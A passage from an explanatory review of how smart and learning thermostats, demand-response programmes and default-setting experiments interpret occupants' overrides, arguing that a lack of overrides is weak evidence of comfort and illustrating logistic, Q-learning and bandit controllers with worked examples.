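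Random prompts can also supply something that no override log contains, which is how often people are uncomfortable and do nothing. By Bayes' rule,

P(override | uncomfortable) = P(uncomfortable | override) × P(override) / P(uncomfortable)

Prompts after thermostat changes give the first term on the right, the thermostat's log gives the second, and random prompts give the denominator. As an invented example, if 60 percent of overrides follow discomfort, people override in 5 percent of the hours they spend at home, and they report discomfort in 20 percent of random prompts, then they override in only 15 percent of uncomfortable hours (0.6 × 0.05 / 0.2), which is the reporting probability for one hour. Without the random prompts, researchers would know that most overrides signal discomfort but not how often people are uncomfortable without overriding.

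The study is small, its participants volunteered, and their responses come from autumn, when homes need little heating or cooling. The researchers also sent no prompts between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., whereas Kane and Sharma found that people made the longest-lasting manual changes late in the evening and left them in place overnight.

Disagreements at home deserve more attention than they get in either dataset. Kane and Sharma found nearly the same waiting times in single-person homes as in the whole dataset and inferred that social factors matter little. But waiting times wouldn't show whose preference had been overruled. In *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole classify how household members deal with one another over temperature, and suggest that households depart from their thermostat's programme partly because their members want different things. When one person changes the temperature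 to please another, the change is evidence of the other person's preference.

### One-off changes read as habits

The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, was an early commercial thermostat that learned from its owner's adjustments. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people about living with one, and ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants liked the Nest overall but found its learning features less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. One reason was that the thermostat could not determine why someone had made an adjustment, so it could treat a one-off change as a lasting preference. For example, it would record the same adjustment whether someone turned up the heat for a visiting grandparent or because they wanted the house warmer every Sunday.

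Another reason was that people found it hard to understand how the thermostat worked. This makes the first problem harder to fix, because the obvious way to undo a wrongly learned setting is to change the thermostat again, which gives it another adjustment to learn from. Any algorithm that sets temperatures from overrides has the same difficulty unless people can mark a change as temporary. Thermostats from ecobee offer several lengths of hold, from two hours to indefinite, and the length chosen hints at whether the change is meant to be temporary, though only weakly if most people accept the default.

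Nest Labs treated inaction as agreement. Its *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that shifted the temperatures in a household's thermostat schedule over several weeks. The final schedule used 5 to 10 percent less heating and cooling on average, and users could change the temperatures back at any time. The company, which was promoting its own product, claimed that this saved energy without sacrificing comfort. If thermal frustration theory is roughly right, a lack of objections is poor evidence that people stayed comfortable, because a small enough shift would never push anyone over the threshold for acting. But people may also have got used to the new temperatures.

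Installing a smart thermostat can change how people set the temperature. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports on a pilot in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, in which the Bonneville Power Administration and a local utility installed Nest thermostats in homes. Average indoor temperatures and heat pump running times fell, but some people raised their settings after installation and others lowered them. Savings varied widely between homes. A thermostat that learns from adjustments may therefore be learning partly from how people react to it.

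### When the utility changes the setpoint

In demand response, a utility cuts electricity consumption at peak times by asking or paying customers to use less. Many programmes do this by changing thermostat settings remotely. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* describes utilities raising cooling setpoints by 2°F to 6°F for hours, regardless of the occupants' comfort. Customers can usually override the change. These events have an advantage over everyday changes for studying overrides, because the utility chooses the time and size of the shift and so knows what people were reacting to.

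Kane and Sharma had too few demand-response events in their data to analyse, so applying their curves to demand response means extrapolating from the changes households ordinarily make to their thermostats. They cite a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which up to 30 percent of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event and 10 percent did so in a three-hour one. Méndez and colleagues, also citing earlier work, say that overrides cancel nearly half of the reductions that direct control of customers' equipment could deliver.

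Households that override once tend to do it again. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covers about 5,000 enrolled ecobee households in the United States, reports that a history of overrides was a critical predictor of how a household would respond to later demand flexibility events. Indoor and outdoor temperature also mattered, and households in semi-detached homes generally overrode most. If the same households override each time, running more events will add more data about them and little about anyone else.

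Researchers disagree about how frugal households will behave. Kane and Sharma warn that people who want to save energy may already keep their home at the limit of what they can bear, so a further shift would make them very uncomfortable. Méndez and colleagues identify a small group, 3.2 percent of their sample, that lets the indoor temperature vary widely and uses little heating and cooling. They expect this group to override rarely, but they studied everyday schedules and haven't yet tested the prediction on actual events. Low use of heating and cooling could mean either that these people tolerate heat and cold unusually well or that they are already at their limit.

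Enrolment and the action a programme requires matter as much as overrides. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with a utility, randomising the timing of peak events separately for each household. This let them compare a household's consumption during an event with its own consumption at other times and with that of households without an event at that moment. In one programme, the utility directly controlled devices such as thermostats, water heaters and car chargers, and customers had to act to opt out. In a second, customers had the same kind of technology but had to start the reduction themselves in an app. In a third, they had no remote control and acted by hand.

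Households under central control cut their consumption by 26 percent on average during three-hour events, while the others cut it by about 5 percent, whether or not they had the app. Having to press a button was enough to cause this fivefold difference. Most people in all three programmes did nothing, which meant taking part under central control and not taking part in the other two. Someone reading only the override log from the centrally controlled programme might conclude that most customers were happy to use less electricity, while someone reading only the app's log might conclude that hardly any were.

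If a household's setpoint drops after a public appeal to save energy in an emergency, its members may be tolerating the cold to help, or they may have gone out. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) uses ecobee records to check for this. Its analysis of setpoints also accounts for whether the motion sensor detected anyone and whether the thermostat was on hold, under automatic control or set to keep the furnace off. Neither the motion readings nor these thermostat settings changed much in response to the emergency.

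*Assessing Thermal Comfort and Participation in Residential Demand Flexibility Programs* (Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest view of what people do during an event other than override it, though it covered only three homes, all in Cordova, Alaska. The researchers scheduled 60 events over one winter, lowering each home's heat pump setpoint by 1°F to 6°F for one to three hours in the late afternoon or evening. They told participants to override whenever they needed to. Nobody overrode a one-hour event. Longer events led to more reactions, and for events of up to two hours, the length mattered more than the size of the setpoint change. Preheating the house for an hour reduced the reactions to long events.

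The researchers treated any rise in indoor temperature of more than 0.3°C during an event as a sign that someone had acted, so they could detect responses that the thermostat did not record. In some three-hour events, participants lit a wood stove or switched on a space heater and left the thermostat alone. A utility monitoring only the heat pump would have recorded a successful event with no override.

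Participants also completed a total of 30 short surveys during events. They wanted to be warmer at a wide range of indoor temperatures, but they said they would adjust the thermostat only when the room was below 18.3°C (65°F). In later interviews, they said being free to override had helped them trust the programme and keep taking part.

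## Office thermostats that learn from overrides

The home studies mostly used override logs afterwards to explain or predict what people did. An office controller can instead act on each override as it arrives. Research centred on Ottawa has produced three algorithms that do this. Gunay built the first at Carleton University and later co-wrote the second with colleagues at Concordia University and BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that makes control software for buildings. The third, tested in a field trial published in 2026, also involved BrainBox AI. All three treat an override as evidence that the temperature was wrong, and a period without one as evidence that it was acceptable.

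### Two curves for each office

Gunay began with records from twenty university offices, all but one of them private. Each thermostat returned to 22°C every day, in summer and winter, and let people change the setpoint by up to 3°C for the rest of the day. Over 11,716 occupied hours, people overrode the setpoint 334 times, or about once every 35 hours. The rate ranged from one override every 7 hours in one office to one every 648 hours in another.

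The chance of an override depended on the temperature. Requests for more heat were about four times as likely at 20°C as at 25°C, and requests for less heat were about five times as likely at 25°C as at 20°C. Gunay described both patterns with logistic regression, a standard way of turning a measurement into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT))

where p is the chance of an override in the next hour, T is the indoor temperature, and a and b are numbers fitted to the record. Each office gets two curves. The "too cold" curve gives the chance that the occupant will raise the setpoint, and it falls as the room warms, so its b is negative. The "too warm" curve gives the chance that the occupant will lower the setpoint, and its b is positive.

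In the heating season, the controller chooses the temperature at which the "too cold" curve equals 0.025, or one request for more heat per 40 occupied hours. In the cooling season, it does the same with the "too warm" curve. The threshold matches the lowest override rate in the twenty offices, which was about one every 40 hours, between 21°C and 24°C.

Rearranging the formula gives the setpoint directly:

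T = (−3.66 − a) / b

where −3.66 is the natural logarithm of 0.025/0.975. As an example, take invented curves with roughly the steepness that Gunay found. If a is 1.94 and b is −0.28 for "too cold", the heating setpoint is (−3.66 − 1.94) / −0.28 = 20°C. If a is −11.66 and b is 0.32 for "too warm", the cooling setpoint is (−3.66 + 11.66) / 0.32 = 25°C.

The method in the ASHRAE Journal article, described earlier, picks the temperatures at which overrides are rarest. Gunay's method picks the coolest winter temperature and the warmest summer temperature at which the occupant overrides the thermostat once in 40 hours, which saves more energy but means the controller is designed to search for the limit of what a person accepts.

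### How quiet hours move the setpoint

Zone controllers have little memory or computing power, so Gunay wrote a version that doesn't need to store the whole record. It starts from a guess and adjusts the curves after every occupied hour:

a ← a + η × (y − p) × p(1 − p)

b ← b + η × (y − p) × p(1 − p) × T

Here y is 1 if the occupant made the override in question and 0 if the hour passed without one, and η is a step size that shrinks as observations accumulate. The term y − p is the surprise. When p is 0.025, the surprise is 0.975 for an override and −0.025 for a quiet hour, so one override moves the curve as far as 39 quiet hours move it back. The setpoint therefore settles where the occupant asks for a change about once in 40 hours.

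Each quiet hour changes the estimates only slightly, but quiet hours made up at least 97 percent of the record in the twenty offices. They matter most at the start, because the suggested starting guess for "too cold" (a = 5, b = −0.25) is very pessimistic. At 22°C it implies a 38 percent chance that the occupant will ask for more heat in the next hour, and applying the 0.025 rule to it directly would give a heating setpoint of 34.7°C. The controller needs a run of quiet hours, or a limit on the setpoint, before it can use the rule sensibly. In one office the curves took about a month to settle.

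Gunay gives two sensible reasons for letting the setpoint relax during quiet hours. The first is the overshooting already mentioned. The second is that people's clothing changes with the seasons, so an override in November is a poor guide to February. A controller that kept every setpoint where the last person left it would learn mainly from overrides people made out of impatience.

The method counts an hour only if a motion sensor indicates that someone was in the room, so a week when a professor works at home doesn't count as evidence that the professor likes the office temperature. In the later field trial, an unused office kept its starting values throughout.

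Occupants sometimes respond to discomfort without using the thermostat. Over ten days in February, one occupant lowered the setpoint whenever the room rose above 22°C, except on two days. On one of those days, the room fell to 12°C after the occupant left, and Gunay infers that the occupant had opened the window instead and forgotten to close it. The learner would have treated the lack of an override as evidence that the room was not too warm.

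### Trials in a laboratory and eight private offices

Gunay first tested the learner in a shared office with its own control network. For a year, control alternated weekly between the learner and the building's usual programme, which held 22°C from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. on weekdays. The weather was nearly identical in the two sets of weeks. The learned setpoints were about 20°C for heating and 25°C for cooling, and the heating panels ran for 254 hours a year, compared with 625 under the usual programme. The journal article *Development and implementation of a thermostat learning algorithm* (Gunay, O'Brien and colleagues, 2017) also describes the method.

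In March 2015 the learner began controlling the temperature in eight private offices, seven of them used by engineering professors and one empty. Eight offices of the same design on the floor above, also with seven professors, kept the usual programme. After a year, the learned setpoints were 2°C to 3°C below the old setpoint of 22°C in winter and 2°C to 3°C above it in summer. The heating panels ran for about 400 hours, compared with about 1,400 upstairs, and the offices used about 75 percent less chilled air between June and August.

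Several things besides the thermostat curves contributed to those savings. The same controller learned when each professor usually arrived and left, and kept the heating low for 130 hours a week instead of 88. The offices probably exchanged heat with the floors above and below, which Gunay warns may have distorted the comparison. The default of 22°C all year was also wasteful. According to Gunay, the ASHRAE comfort standard would have allowed 21°C in winter and 24°C in summer without any learning.

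The evidence on comfort is thinner. When occupied, the test offices averaged 20.6°C in the heating season, compared with 21.5°C upstairs. In the cooling season they averaged 22.8°C, compared with 21.3°C upstairs. These differences are smaller than the changes in setpoint and probably didn't cause serious discomfort. Nobody in the test offices complained about temperature after the learner started. The professors overrode it once every 3 to 25 weeks, which Gunay takes to mean that they were satisfied overall.

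But the learner was designed to produce infrequent overrides. The 0.025 rule aims for roughly one override per 40 occupied hours, whoever the occupant is. The professors spent about ten hours a week in their offices on average, so a rate of one override every three or four weeks is roughly what the rule should produce. Gunay also found that the rooms stayed within the learned temperature range for more than 92 percent of occupied time. That shows the equipment could hold the setpoints, but it isn't an independent check on comfort because the range came from overrides and quiet hours.

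Gunay decided against a survey because each group had only seven people, busy professors would not keep filling in questionnaires, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching them. These are good reasons not to run weekly surveys during the trial, but weaker reasons not to talk with each of the seven once at the end, when their answers could no longer affect the recorded overrides.

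### A learner that copies the occupant

Gunay's learner assumes that override behaviour follows a logistic curve. Reinforcement learning does not need that assumption, which *Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predicting Occupant Preferences in Thermostat Set-Points* (2023) presents as the method's main advantage. The program works with a state (what it can observe, such as indoor temperature and time of day), an action (for example, choosing a setpoint) and a reward.

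Many reinforcement learning studies base the comfort part of the reward on Fanger's predicted mean vote or a fixed comfort range, so their programs learn to meet a preset standard of comfort rather than the occupants' own preferences. Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues (2024), in *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning*, used unsolicited overrides instead. Their algorithm is off-policy, which means it can learn from actions it didn't choose. When an occupant overrides the setpoint, the program can treat that choice as an example to imitate.

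The best-known off-policy method, and the one in the 2023 study, is Q-learning. The program keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), estimating how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best value available there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. It matters in a building because heating started at seven in the morning affects comfort at nine.

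In a simple example of how an override changes the table, the program ignores future rewards (γ = 0) and energy use, α is 0.5, and every entry starts at 0. The reward is 1 for an hour without an override and −1 for an hour with one. The program holds 21°C on a winter morning, and the occupant turns it up to 22°C. The entry for 21°C becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5. The next hour passes at 22°C without an override, and that entry becomes 0.5. The next time the same conditions occur, the program will choose 22°C, which only the occupant had tried before. A penalty for energy use would lower the value of 22°C and give the program a reason to try 21°C again.

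Trying out uncertain options in this way is called exploration, and in an office each trial may make someone uncomfortable. Elehwany and colleagues report that their program needed very little exploration. They tested it on several kinds of simulated occupant in EnergyPlus, a widely used simulator of building energy use, and it quickly learned the preferences of every kind. It saved substantial energy for most of them, but the savings varied with the occupants' preferences and how erratically they used the thermostat.

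### Occupants made from formulas

A simulated occupant of this sort usually overrides the thermostat at random, with a probability that depends on the indoor temperature. At each time step, the simulation calculates this probability, draws a number between 0 and 1, and records an override if the number is below the probability. It then draws the size of the change from a range seen in real data. Researchers can simulate years of heating seasons this way without making anyone cold, and they know exactly what the simulated person wants.

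In *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024) used thermostat data from homes to define two types of occupant, "Average" and "Tolerant", and fitted logistic override models of the same general form as Gunay's. *CityLearn v2* (2024) describes a simulation platform for testing energy controllers across groups of buildings. It outlines a similar method, which groups occupants by the setpoints they prefer, models each group's chance of an override, and then estimates how far they move the setpoint.

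The recipe also leaves out some occupants. In the case study that *CityLearn v2* draws on, 7 of 20 occupants raised their setpoints at times unrelated to any environmental variable, and the groups come from the remaining data. Excluding those occupants is reasonable if the aim is to model discomfort, but the simulation then includes only people whose overrides follow the temperature fairly closely.

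Other studies replace the override with a model of comfort. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compares three reinforcement learners against "Comfort Oracles", models that predict each participant's preference from body and environmental sensors. The dataset contains no thermostat settings or indoor air temperatures, so the learners choose relative levels of warming or cooling instead of setpoints. The oracles predict a preference at every step, although a person in an office may go weeks without expressing one.

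### The 2026 bandit trial

The third algorithm again ran in a real building. *Adaptive thermostat preference learning using behaviour nudging and multi-armed bandits* was published in *Energy & Buildings* in March 2026, and BrainBox AI summarises it in *Comfort speaks in more than one way*. BrainBox AI sells building controls, and its founder, Jean-Simon Venne, co-wrote both this study and the 2024 one, so the company has an interest in promoting the work.

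A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone must choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Unlike full reinforcement learning, the basic version ignores how today's choice affects tomorrow's situation, so it is simpler and usually needs less data.

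In the Ottawa trial, held in a university building, the options were temperature settings. The system changed the temperature slightly and waited. It counted a win if energy use fell and nobody responded, and a loss if somebody overrode the change. It kept a separate record for each zone.

The arithmetic of such an update is short. Suppose, with invented figures, that a zone's default is 22°C, that a day at 21°C saves 8 percent of heating energy, and that a day at 20.5°C saves 12 percent. So far, 21°C has had 8 wins and no losses, and 20.5°C has had 4 wins and 2 losses. One common estimate of the chance of a win adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each record, which stops the program from being too sure after a few days:

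21°C: (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.90, and 0.90 × 8 = 7.2

20.5°C: (4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.625, and 0.625 × 12 = 7.5

The second figure in each line is the expected saving, counting a day with an override as zero. The program therefore picks 20.5°C. If someone overrides that day, the estimate for 20.5°C falls to 5/9, or 0.56, the expected saving falls to 6.7, and the program returns to 21°C. If nobody overrides, the estimate rises to 6/9, or 0.67, and the expected saving rises to 8.0, which strengthens the case for staying at 20.5°C.

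A bandit also has to keep testing options that look slightly worse, in case the early results were luck. Thompson sampling, one popular method, draws a random win rate for each option from the range that fits its record and chooses the option with the highest draw. Options with few trials have wide ranges, so they still get chosen occasionally. A bandit also needs to ignore days when the zone is empty, as Gunay's learner ignores empty hours, or every holiday will count as a win for the coldest setting.

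According to BrainBox AI, the zones ended up with different temperatures. In one, people accepted slightly cooler winter conditions, and energy savings reached 12.7 percent. In another, occupants preferred more warmth, and the system kept it warmer. The 12.7 percent is the best result from one zone, so it is weak evidence of savings across the whole building. The warm zone is more interesting because it shows that ordinary overrides can stop a controller from lowering the temperature to save more energy.

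### What a reward for fewer overrides pays for

BrainBox AI's summary describes how the system uses occupants' reactions: "If they are comfortable, nothing happens." That is plausible, but the learner relies on the converse, that occupants are comfortable if nothing happens.

The difference can be put in the terms of the earlier sections. Ignoring routine changes, the chance of an override in a given hour is roughly

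P(override) = r × d

where d is the chance that the person is uncomfortable during that hour and r is the reporting probability for one hour. A program that loses reward for each override therefore gains just as much when r halves as when d halves.

Under Gunay's threshold, the learner settles when r × d = 0.025, where r is the share of uncomfortable hours in which a person acts and d is the share of all hours that are uncomfortable. Someone who acts in half of their uncomfortable hours ends up uncomfortable 5 percent of the time, while someone who acts in one out of twenty ends up uncomfortable half the time. If r is below 0.025, the product can't reach the threshold even if every hour is uncomfortable, and the setpoint drifts until it reaches the operator's limit. These figures overstate the discomfort because they treat r as fixed, and people are presumably more likely to act as they get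 colder. Still, if two people have identical preferences, the one who seldom touches the thermostat can end up with a much less comfortable room.

Occupants may also stop using overrides because they don't work. About a third of the overrides in Gunay's twenty offices were requests for a cooler room in the heating season or a warmer one in the cooling season. The building often couldn't meet them because the cooling plant was off in winter and the heating plant was off in summer. If occupants press the button several times, feel no change and give up, a learning thermostat would treat the drop in overrides as growing satisfaction.

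The 2023 Q-learning study reports fewer occupant interactions as one of its successes. This is fair within the simulation, because the simulated occupants follow the same override formula throughout, so fewer overrides mean the temperature has moved closer to what the formula favours. Real occupants may also override less because they have given up, which a simulation with a fixed formula can't reproduce. An engineer therefore can't tell from a good simulated result which explanation will hold in an office.

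Simulations of demand response raise the same question. IBPSA-USA's *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, the summary of a 2025 talk, reports that simulated occupants overrode about 21 percent of winter events in which a utility lowered their heating. Peak electricity use still fell by 17 percent, and the summary describes comfort as maintained. If that judgement is based on the 79 percent of events without an override, it assumes that occupants who didn't override were comfortable, which is what most needs checking.

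A better design gives the simulated person a state of comfort that the learner can't see. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, Korkusuz's master's-style simulation exercise at Delft University of Technology, did this with Fanger's predicted mean vote. One learner received the vote as its reward, and another received a reward inferred from simulated thermostat use. The first kept the vote between −0.2 and 0.2, and the second between −0.6 and 0.6. By Fanger's companion index, about 6 percent of people would be dissatisfied at the edge of the narrower range and about 12 percent at the edge of the wider one. Learning from thermostat use therefore worked, but it estimated what the person wanted only roughly, even with an occupant who never lost interest in the thermostat.

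### How good the safeguards are

Designers of these systems can answer much of this criticism. The systems change the temperature in small steps, so one wrong inference does limited harm, and anyone who dislikes the result can override it at once. Each zone learns separately, so tolerant occupants in one zone don't set the temperature for everybody else. Overriding also takes some effort, which makes an override credible evidence of what the occupant wants.

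Learning from overrides works best in private offices, provided that occupants know they can change the setpoint. Gunay's field trial met both conditions. The professors had their own offices, with nobody to object to a change, and Gunay told them they could adjust their setpoints, which made discomfort more likely to lead to a recorded override. Most zones have several occupants, and the person who uses the thermostat may not be the one who is cold.

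Changing the setpoint in small steps protects people less than it seems to. The steps are small so that each is easy to ignore, but ignoring one triggers the next. The professors' heating setpoints moved by 2°C to 3°C over the trial. As with Nest's gradual changes to household schedules, a series of small steps can bring people close to the point at which they would act and leave them there.

Overriding a thermostat takes effort, which makes an override stronger evidence of discomfort but also means that the lack of one is weaker evidence of comfort. An afternoon without overrides shows only that nobody was uncomfortable enough to get up and change the setting, and occupants may still have been quite uncomfortable. These thermostats record far more hours without an override than with one.

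Companies tend to treat a lack of overrides or complaints as strong evidence that occupants are satisfied. Facilities Dive reports on trials of an AI room controller from the equipment maker Schneider, at three of the company's own offices in Montreal and Edmonton and a fourth site in Ottawa. Very few users switched the AI feature off, although doing so was easy, and a company representative took this as a sign that people weren't noticing a problem. That may be right, but someone who is cold has to suspect the AI before switching it off, and many people would sooner blame the weather or the window.

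The easiest check would be to ask occupants, starting in the zones where the learner has saved the most. In the Ottawa bandit trial, that would be the zone with the 12.7 percent saving. Its occupants may like cooler rooms, in which case a short conversation would confirm the result. Asking is less important in the warm zone, because its occupants have already made their preference known.

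## A dormitory experiment on why people leave the thermostat alone

In Gunay's office trial, no one asked the professors why they so seldom touched their thermostats. Nelson-Poteet (2025) asked students that question for *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, after an experiment in which university staff changed the thermostat defaults in 566 dormitory rooms without telling the residents. Staff assigned the defaults more or less at random, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups' settings.

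### The thermostat and the schedules

The rooms, mostly doubles, were in five halls with identical thermostats. Heating came on below 72°F (22.2°C) and cooling above 75°F (23.9°C). Residents could shift both setpoints together by up to 3°F in either direction, in steps of half a degree, and staff could make the same shift remotely. At a setting of −3, heating came on below 69°F and cooling above 72°F.

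In early October 2024, staff returned every room to a setting of 0. They then left about a fifth of the rooms alone as a control group and put the others on one of four schedules for four weeks. Under the two gradual schedules, the default was 0 in the first week and fell by a degree a week until it reached −3. Under the two abrupt schedules, it was −3 from the first week. Rooms on one gradual and one abrupt schedule were reset to the default at about 6 a.m. every weekday, and rooms on the other two only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Residents could change the setting at any time, but the change lasted only until the next reset. The building's software recorded each room every hour and continued for more than two weeks after the resets stopped.

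Staff had tried the schedules that spring on different students in the same rooms. They abandoned the warm-weather pilot after a week because so many students complained about the temperature. The main experiment ran in mild autumn weather, averaging about 57°F (14°C) outside, so its results are weak evidence about summer.

### Similar students, different settings

The table gives each group's average setting in °F. Week 0 is the few days between the first reset and the start of the schedules, and by week 6 the resets had stopped.

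| Group | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.86 | −1.44 | −1.59 | −1.69 | −1.71 | −1.69 |
| Gradual, twice weekly | −1.04 | −1.01 | −1.58 | −2.08 | −2.86 | −2.71 |
| Gradual, daily | −0.59 | −0.41 | −1.13 | −1.99 | −2.91 | −2.53 |
| Abrupt, twice weekly | −1.03 | −2.83 | −2.67 | −2.75 | −2.91 | −2.73 |
| Abrupt, daily | −1.00 | −2.86 | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.64 |

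Students in the control group turned their rooms down without prompting, to about −1.7°F on average. Rooms with a default of −3 stayed close to −3. A system that treated settings as preferences would conclude that the second group wanted their rooms more than a degree cooler than the first, although the main difference between the groups was where their rooms fell on a list.

The groups weren't quite identical at the start, so Nelson-Poteet subtracts the starting gap from the later one:

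effect = (S_group, week − S_control, week) − (S_group, start − S_control, start)

where S is the average setting. For the abrupt rooms with daily resets, the effect in week 4 is

(−2.84 + 1.71) − (−1.00 + 0.86) = −0.99°F

In 188 rooms, a third of the total, nobody changed the setting during the four weeks. In the gradual groups, the records for these rooms were 0, −1, −2 and −3 in successive weeks, as if the occupants had wanted to be a degree cooler every Monday.

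About 24 percent of control rooms stayed at 0 for all four weeks, while about 64 percent of abrupt rooms stayed at −3. Some of that gap probably reflects real preferences. About 25 percent of control rooms stayed at 0 throughout week 4, so the others must have averaged about −2.3 that week. The −3 default was therefore closer than 0 to what the more active students chose, and fewer of them had a reason to change it.

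But the setting couldn't go below −3. Nearly two-thirds of the hourly readings were at that limit, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at +3. The same readings could come from a student who would have liked 65°F, one who was content, or one who thought the thermostat was broken.

Frequent resets meant more work for the students who already used the thermostat. In the abrupt groups, residents made 3.8 changes per room over the four weeks when staff reset the rooms daily and 2.3 when they did so twice a week. The share of rooms that never left −3 was 64 percent in both groups. Judged by overrides alone, the group with daily resets would seem much less satisfied, though both had the same default.

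According to the thesis's abstract, the effort of repeatedly changing the setting is a main cause of the default effect. The results from weeks 5 and 6 are evidence against this. Once the resets had stopped, a single change would have lasted, yet 76 to 81 percent of the rooms in each of the four groups stayed at −3 throughout week 6.

### What the students said

Researchers had found strong default effects in other decisions long before the dormitory experiment. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, describes a study in which 82 percent of participants chose to be organ donors when donating was the default and 42 percent when it wasn't. In another, 86 percent of new employees joined a retirement plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 50 percent when they had to sign up. White adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

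Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* gives three usual explanations for why people keep a default: they take it as a recommendation, keeping it is easier than changing it, and they come to feel they already own it. The last hardly applies to a room temperature. Nelson-Poteet's survey covered the first two, along with guilt about wasting energy, not thinking of the thermostat, and not knowing how to use it.

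The survey went to 1,147 students about two weeks after the resets stopped, and 235, about a fifth, completed it. The sample is weak because so few replied, 63 percent of respondents were women, and students who ignore their thermostat may well have ignored the survey too. Most respondents also shared a room, so the person who answered may not have been the one who changed the setting.

Before the survey, 24 percent of respondents did not know how to adjust the temperature of their room. When asked whether the thermostat worked correctly, 27 percent said yes, 27 percent said no, and about 45 percent were unsure. Staff checked every room after the experiment and found no broken thermostats. One student in the spring pilot had tried the thermostat once and reported that "it didn't work, so I never did so again".

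The deadband, the gap between the heating and cooling setpoints, may explain some of this. Most rooms settled at around 71°F to 71.5°F, whatever the default. At a setting of −3, the deadband runs from 69°F to 72°F, so a room at 71.5°F gets neither heating nor cooling. If a cold student raises the setting by two degrees, the deadband becomes 71°F to 74°F, which still includes 71.5°F, so the heating stays off. The student could reasonably conclude that the thermostat is broken.

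Nelson-Poteet notes that the 24 percent who did not know how to adjust the thermostat closely matches the 24 percent of control rooms that never left 0. The match is probably a coincidence, because the first figure counts people and the second counts rooms. In a double room, ignorance alone keeps the setting where it is only if neither student knows how to change it. If roommates' knowledge were unrelated, that would be true of only about 6 percent of rooms (0.24 × 0.24). Roommates can teach each other, so their knowledge is presumably related and the real figure could be higher, but it would reach 24 percent only if, in every room, either both students knew or neither did.

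About 82 percent of respondents said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier, for example through an app, and 37 percent ticked effort as an influence on their decision. (The thesis gives 21 percent, which is effort's share of all the boxes ticked.) Besides their own comfort, the most common consideration was a roommate's or guest's comfort, which 66 percent ticked. In the halls' lounges and study rooms, which used the same kind of thermostat, only 28 percent knew how to change the temperature. One student wrote, "It's not my space alone so I should not have control over it."

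The other explanations had less support. More than half of respondents, 54 percent, saw the default as the recommended temperature, but their rooms averaged 3.3 changes over the four weeks, compared with 3.7 in the other respondents' rooms. Only 20 percent ticked the environment as a reason. To test whether students had not thought of the thermostat, Nelson-Poteet treated the survey as a reminder and checked for later changes in 156 rooms. Someone changed the setting in 43 of them before the recording ended, on average nearly two days after the survey.

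The survey had also told everyone that they could change the temperature, so the experiment roughly tests whether people left the thermostat alone because they didn't know they could adjust it. Most still did nothing, at least in the short time left. Either they were content, or they thought the thermostat was broken and the survey hadn't changed their minds.

### An earlier experiment in offices

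The closest precedent is *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment in an office building of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Researchers randomly changed the default on office thermostats during the heating season and recorded employees' settings over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. Part of this drop could have been mechanical because the thermostats had a maximum setting, but the researchers attributed 65 percent of it to occupants' behavior.

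The Delaware result is about the same size. Over the four weeks, a default 3°F below the control group's lowered the setting in the abrupt rooms by 1.0°F to 1.1°F, or roughly a third of a degree for each degree of difference in the default. The lower limit of −3 makes the comparison rough. Still, in both buildings, a system that treated settings as preferences would have mistaken about a third of any change in the default for a change in what people wanted.

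Brown and colleagues also found that the default had less effect on employees who had adjusted their thermostats more before the experiment. This fits the Delaware rooms, where the settings of people who never touched the thermostat followed the default exactly. *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, the working-paper version, reports no sign that shared offices differed from single ones.

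The studies disagree about whether to change a default slowly. At the OECD, cutting the default by 1°C lowered the settings people chose more than cutting it by 2°C. In Singapore, Somasundaram, Koch and Lim (*Raising the AC temperature in the tropics*, 2023) found that people kept their air conditioning warmer when they raised it in two steps than all at once. But the trial gave people targets and compared them with a "no-incentive" group, so it wasn't purely a test of defaults. Nelson-Poteet found no advantage for gradual change and suggests that it may matter only when the change is large. The default of −3 was only about 1.3°F below what the control group chose.

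Two other studies found that defaults had almost no effect on the temperatures people chose. Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, in *Nudges for People Who Think*, showed people defaults between 14°C and 32°C and asked them to choose a hypothetical thermostat setting. The choices did not vary systematically with the default, and participants were often suspicious of it. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Why information matters more than temperature rules* (2025) describes a survey of 266 students. Telling them to assume a default of 18°C made no meaningful difference, but a short note on health recommendations lowered the average choice from 21.5°C to 20.5°C.

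These results are more compatible with the Delaware ones than they first appear. Both surveys required everyone to name a temperature. In a real room, the easiest choice is to leave the thermostat alone, and most of the default's influence comes from people who do that. The surveys suggest that people have fairly stable preferences when asked for them, which makes it harder to argue that the students who left their thermostats alone had no preference at all.

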